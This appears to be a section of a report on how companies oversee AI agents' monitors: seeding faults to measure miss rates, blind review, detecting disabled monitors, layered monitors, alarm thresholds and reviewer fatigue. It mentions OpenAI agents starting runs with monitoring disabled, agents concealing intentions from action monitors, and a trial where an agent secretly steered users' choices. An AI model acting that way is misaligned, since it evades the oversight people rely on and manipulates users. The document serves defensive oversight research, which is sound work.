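### Seeded faults that the monitor lets through

A company cannot measure how well reviewers search after an all-clear if they see a real missed action only once every two months. It can plant known faults among the real actions, as airports do when they add images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, American clinical laboratories must likewise test samples whose results the examiners know but the laboratory does not.

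AI companies already test their monitors this way. Apollo Research, the safety organisation that published *Handoff*, inserted synthetic attacks into real records of coding agents' work and gave Anthropic the ones that auto mode's classifier missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The synthetic attacks exposed weaknesses that Anthropic could fix, but their miss rate does not predict the rate on ordinary work.

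*Handoff* found no published test of this kind for the people who review what the monitors pass on. It proposes measuring the team's miss rate, which is the share of seeded flaws that get past both the monitor and the reviewers. To learn whether an all-clear makes reviewers less careful, the company would need to show the same flaws to some reviewers who work without a monitor.

It would also need enough faults that the monitor misses. If the monitor misses 17% of faults, getting 100 misses would take about 590 faults. The company could test the faults on the monitor in advance and keep only the ones it misses. It could instead hide the alarm on some faults that the monitor caught, but people would probably spot these more easily than the monitor's real misses. With 100 faults, a measured human detection rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

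A fault planted in working code could reach customers if reviewers missed it, so someone has to keep a list of planted faults and remove each one before release. Tests also tend to overstate how well reviewers perform. *Handoff* warns that people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. Adding 20 faults to a day's unflagged actions would also make harmful ones about 13 times as common, and people find common targets more easily. This would inflate the measured detection rate, but it would also help reviewers catch real harmful actions for as long as the company kept planting faults.

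### Judging before seeing the verdict

In the chest X-ray study by Ueda and colleagues, readers who searched the image before seeing the software's marks almost never dropped a real cancer they had found because the software hadn't marked it. Nobody seems to have run the same test on people overseeing AI agents.

*Handoff* cites a trial in which 86% of people's choices matched the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. This result is a reason to worry about reviewers who see an agent's recommendation first, but *Handoff* does not report how often people chose the same options without an agent, so the figure doesn't measure the agent's influence. The trial also tested advice from an agent rather than verdicts from a monitor.

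A company could mix the day's 48 flagged actions with 100 randomly chosen unflagged ones in a single queue, without marking which were flagged. The reviewer would record a judgement on each action before seeing whether the monitor had flagged it. About 6% of the actions in the queue would be harmful, compared with 0.02% of the unflagged actions alone, so she would have more reason to keep looking. The company could also use her first judgements as a baseline for how well she reviews without the monitor's help.

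She would, however, lose the monitor's help with the actions it flagged. Anthropic's testers, who had no verdict to go by, refused only 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. She should therefore see the alarms after her first judgement and look again at any action where she and the monitor disagree. If she never saw the alarms, the company would need a rule like the one in the ScreenTrustCAD study, where the AI could send a case for further discussion by itself.

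A blind first reading is also too slow for an agent that is still running. *Handoff* describes an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An urgent alarm should go straight to someone who can stop the agent. The unlabelled queue should contain only actions that have finished or that the system has put on hold.

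### Showing what the monitor checked, and that it was on

An unflagged action may never have reached the monitor, perhaps because it came from a tool that nobody had connected to it. Like the unprocessed scans in the earlier example, such an action is about six times as risky as one the monitor checked and passed.

Monitoring is also incomplete in practice. According to *Handoff*, Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI monitors "most" of the settings in which it uses its frontier models. If logs marked each unmonitored action "not checked", auditors would know where to look first. This label might also avoid the extra misses that explicit all-clears caused in the mammogram experiments, though no experiment has compared the two labels in agents' logs.

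Sometimes an entire monitor is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant for internal use that turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the record of what the filters had flagged. Reviewers received nothing, just as they would have if every chat had been harmless. Anthropic later had a newer model search every message people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. This search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the original transcripts.

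The number of alarms can reveal a complete failure. A monitor that usually raises 48 a day and suddenly raises none is almost certainly off. But if it stopped recognising harmful actions and kept making its usual false alarms, the daily count would fall from 48 to 40, which is within the normal variation. To detect this kind of failure, the company has to send the monitor known harmful examples and check that it flags them. If it normally catches 83% and now catches 40%, about 20 examples would usually reveal the change. These tests cover only the kinds of harm that the company has thought of. They take a little computing time and need no human attention unless one fails.

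A separate system outside the agents' control should send the examples and report any failure. *Handoff* reports that OpenAI's own agents have started runs with monitoring disabled.

### Second monitors with different weaknesses

If a second monitor also missed 17% of harmful actions and its misses were unrelated to the first one's, both would miss 0.3 of the ten harmful actions on average. The second monitor would also add about 40 false alarms. If it caught only a fifth of the harmful actions the first one missed, both would miss 1.4 on average, and it would still add the same number of false alarms.

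The outcome depends on whether the two monitors use different evidence. Anthropic argues that auto mode's classifier, which judges an agent's actions without seeing its reasoning, complements monitors that read the reasoning. The classifier may catch a rule-breaking action by an agent that conceals its intentions, and a reasoning monitor may catch an agent whose actions look innocent but whose reasoning reveals its purpose. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic did not report how many of the classifier's 52 test cases a reasoning monitor would have caught. *Handoff* warns that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, which is most likely when both are versions of one model.

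Adding monitors reduces misses only if later monitors see actions that earlier ones passed and can raise an alarm by themselves. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the fast filter alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage, which examines only what the filter flagged, cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17% because it clears some of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

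OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automatic layers before any human response. The lowest uses activation probes to look for signs of trouble in a model's internal calculations. Above it are an AI reviewer and two layers of automated investigation. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic. Such audits matter most for actions that no layer flagged, because otherwise nobody would know which problems every layer misses.

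An expensive second monitor could check all 500 consequential actions and a random tenth of the others, at about 15% of the cost of checking everything. Unlike a tired person, it would check the last action as carefully as the first. But a wrong all-clear from the second monitor can reassure people even more than one from the first. The experiments with AI code reviewers also showed that a model may accept another tool's assurances without checking them, so the second monitor should judge each action before it sees the first one's verdict.

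### Setting the threshold for a reviewer with limited time

A monitor that raises alarms on weaker evidence misses fewer harmful actions, but someone has to deal with the extra alarms. The two stages of auto mode provide real figures for this tradeoff. Suppose an alarm in the example stops an action only if a reviewer confirms it, and she recognises 95% of the harmful actions she examines.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
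|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 849 | 40 |
| Harmful actions stopped if she examines every alarm | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Harmful actions stopped if she has time for 100 alarms | 1.0 | 7.9 |

The more sensitive setting stops one more harmful action a day than the stricter one if the reviewer has unlimited time and attention. If she can examine only 100 alarms, chosen at random, it stops seven fewer. If she had time for all 858 alarms but fatigue lowered her detection rate below about 84%, she would still stop fewer harmful actions than with the stricter setting.

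*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets the monitor's false-alarm rate according to how many cases people can review. It describes earlier research in which people could examine only 2% of an agent's tasks. Some monitors cannot meet such a limit. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 5% of harmless cases, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 5%.

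*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates the effect of reviewer fatigue. It assumes that one reviewer is fully reliable for 25 cases and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case. When the monitor refers every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 42% when it refers 64% of actions.

If the limit on alarms is high enough to fill the reviewer's whole day, she will postpone the audits of unflagged actions, since nobody notices when an audit doesn't happen. A company could reserve part of her time for audits. If she has five hours and spends two minutes on each case, she has just enough time to examine 48 alarms and 100 unflagged actions.

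The pipeline also needs a plan for a sudden rise in alarms. *Handoff* gives the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company where people review about 50 a week. At that rate, clearing them would take nearly two years. Staff would work faster in an emergency, but probably not a hundred times faster, so the company should decide beforehand at what point it will pause the agents rather than let the queue grow.

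### When people catch less than the monitor

Much of this effort would be wasted if people seldom recognise what the monitor misses. Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands that its classifier allowed. A reviewer who caught the same share of harmful actions among the 9,952 unflagged actions in the example, at ten seconds per action, would work more than 300 hours for each one she caught. Routine approval also slows the work. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although more active developers may be more likely to adopt it.

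On these numbers, people's time is better spent on fewer decisions. If a reviewer gave three minutes to each of the 500 consequential actions and caught half of the 1.2 harmful ones among them, she would need about 42 hours per catch. Half is optimistic, because the browser-agent studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed that more information does not guarantee better judgement. But even if she caught only 10%, she would do better than by glancing at everything.

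The argument against routine review depends on how often people catch the monitor's misses, which may differ from their overall detection rate. A reviewer who catches only 30% of all harmful actions could still be useful if she catches 60% of those the monitor misses, perhaps because she knows what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had misjudged what the user had agreed to. The person who gave the instruction should be able to judge that better than a paid tester working on someone else's code.

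The argument also relies on the monitor's average performance on past cases. It fails if the monitor is off, if agents start doing work the monitor was not built to judge, or if harmful actions come mainly from agents that act where the monitor is weak. The monitor may then catch far less than 83%, and a company that has stopped checking unflagged actions will be slow to find out. The argument also fails if one miss would be catastrophic, because preventing it could be worth far more than 300 hours of review.

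The testers' detection rate may have been low partly because they had to answer so many prompts. A reviewer who sees 100 selected actions a day, with time to open the files involved, might do much better. The company could test this by seeding faults among those actions. If she still missed nearly all of them, the company should replace her review with a second monitor or with limits on what agents can do.

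### An experiment on silence

Researchers could make the missing comparison outlined earlier, of the same work with and without a silent monitor. Using recorded logs would avoid running anything dangerous.

Programmers would each read 40 short logs of an agent's work and decide for each one whether to stop the agent. Four logs would contain a harmful action. Participants would be randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first would have no monitor, the second would see only a monitor's alarms, and the third would see the alarms and the word "clear" on every log the monitor didn't flag. The monitor would flag three of the four harmful logs and nine of the 36 harmless ones.

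| Condition | Group | Harmful logs per person | Harmless logs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 | 4 | 36 |
| Silence | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| "Clear" | 3 | 1 | 27 |
| Alarm | 2 and 3 | 3 | 9 |

The researchers would choose at random, for each participant, which harmful log had no alarm. Across participants, every harmful action would then appear in all four conditions, so differences between conditions could not come from some actions being harder to spot. Participants would know the monitor's error rates. An alarm would triple the odds of harm and an all-clear would cut them to a third, so the two signals would be equally informative, even though only a quarter of the alarms and 96% of the all-clears would be right. A good decision maker would therefore shift their cutoff equally far in each direction, and an unequal shift would be evidence that people weigh the two signals differently.

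The main outcome would be the share of harmful actions that participants stop when the monitor is silent, compared with the share they stop without a monitor. The researchers should also record how often participants stop harmless work, which they would need to calculate cutoffs and to distinguish skill at spotting harm from general caution. Reading times and the files that participants open would show whether they had stopped looking or had seen the evidence without recognising it. Participants should also rate their confidence, because someone who misses a harmful action but feels unsure might still ask a colleague.

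By the earlier estimate, the study would need about 170 people per group to show a fall in the detection rate from 39% to 25%, since each person sees only one harmful log on which the monitor is silent. For three groups, that is 510 people and, at two minutes per log, about 680 hours of reading. Telling the effect of silence apart from that of a "clear" message would take more people, about 540 per group if the message lowered detection further, from 25% to 18%. The researchers should first run a small trial to find harmful actions that unaided people catch about half the time, because with actions as hard to catch as those in Anthropic's study, showing a proportionally equal fall would take about 640 people per group.

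Even if the experiment found no difference between groups of 170 people, a fall of up to ten percentage points would still be possible. One log in ten would also contain a harmful action, far more than in real work, and the harmful actions the monitor missed would be no harder to spot than those it caught. The 80-minute session may also be too short if people stop checking only after weeks in which unflagged actions have always seemed safe. A company could test for that by planting the same harmful actions in its reviewers' ordinary work, showing the monitor's verdicts to some reviewers but not others, and repeating the comparison every few months.
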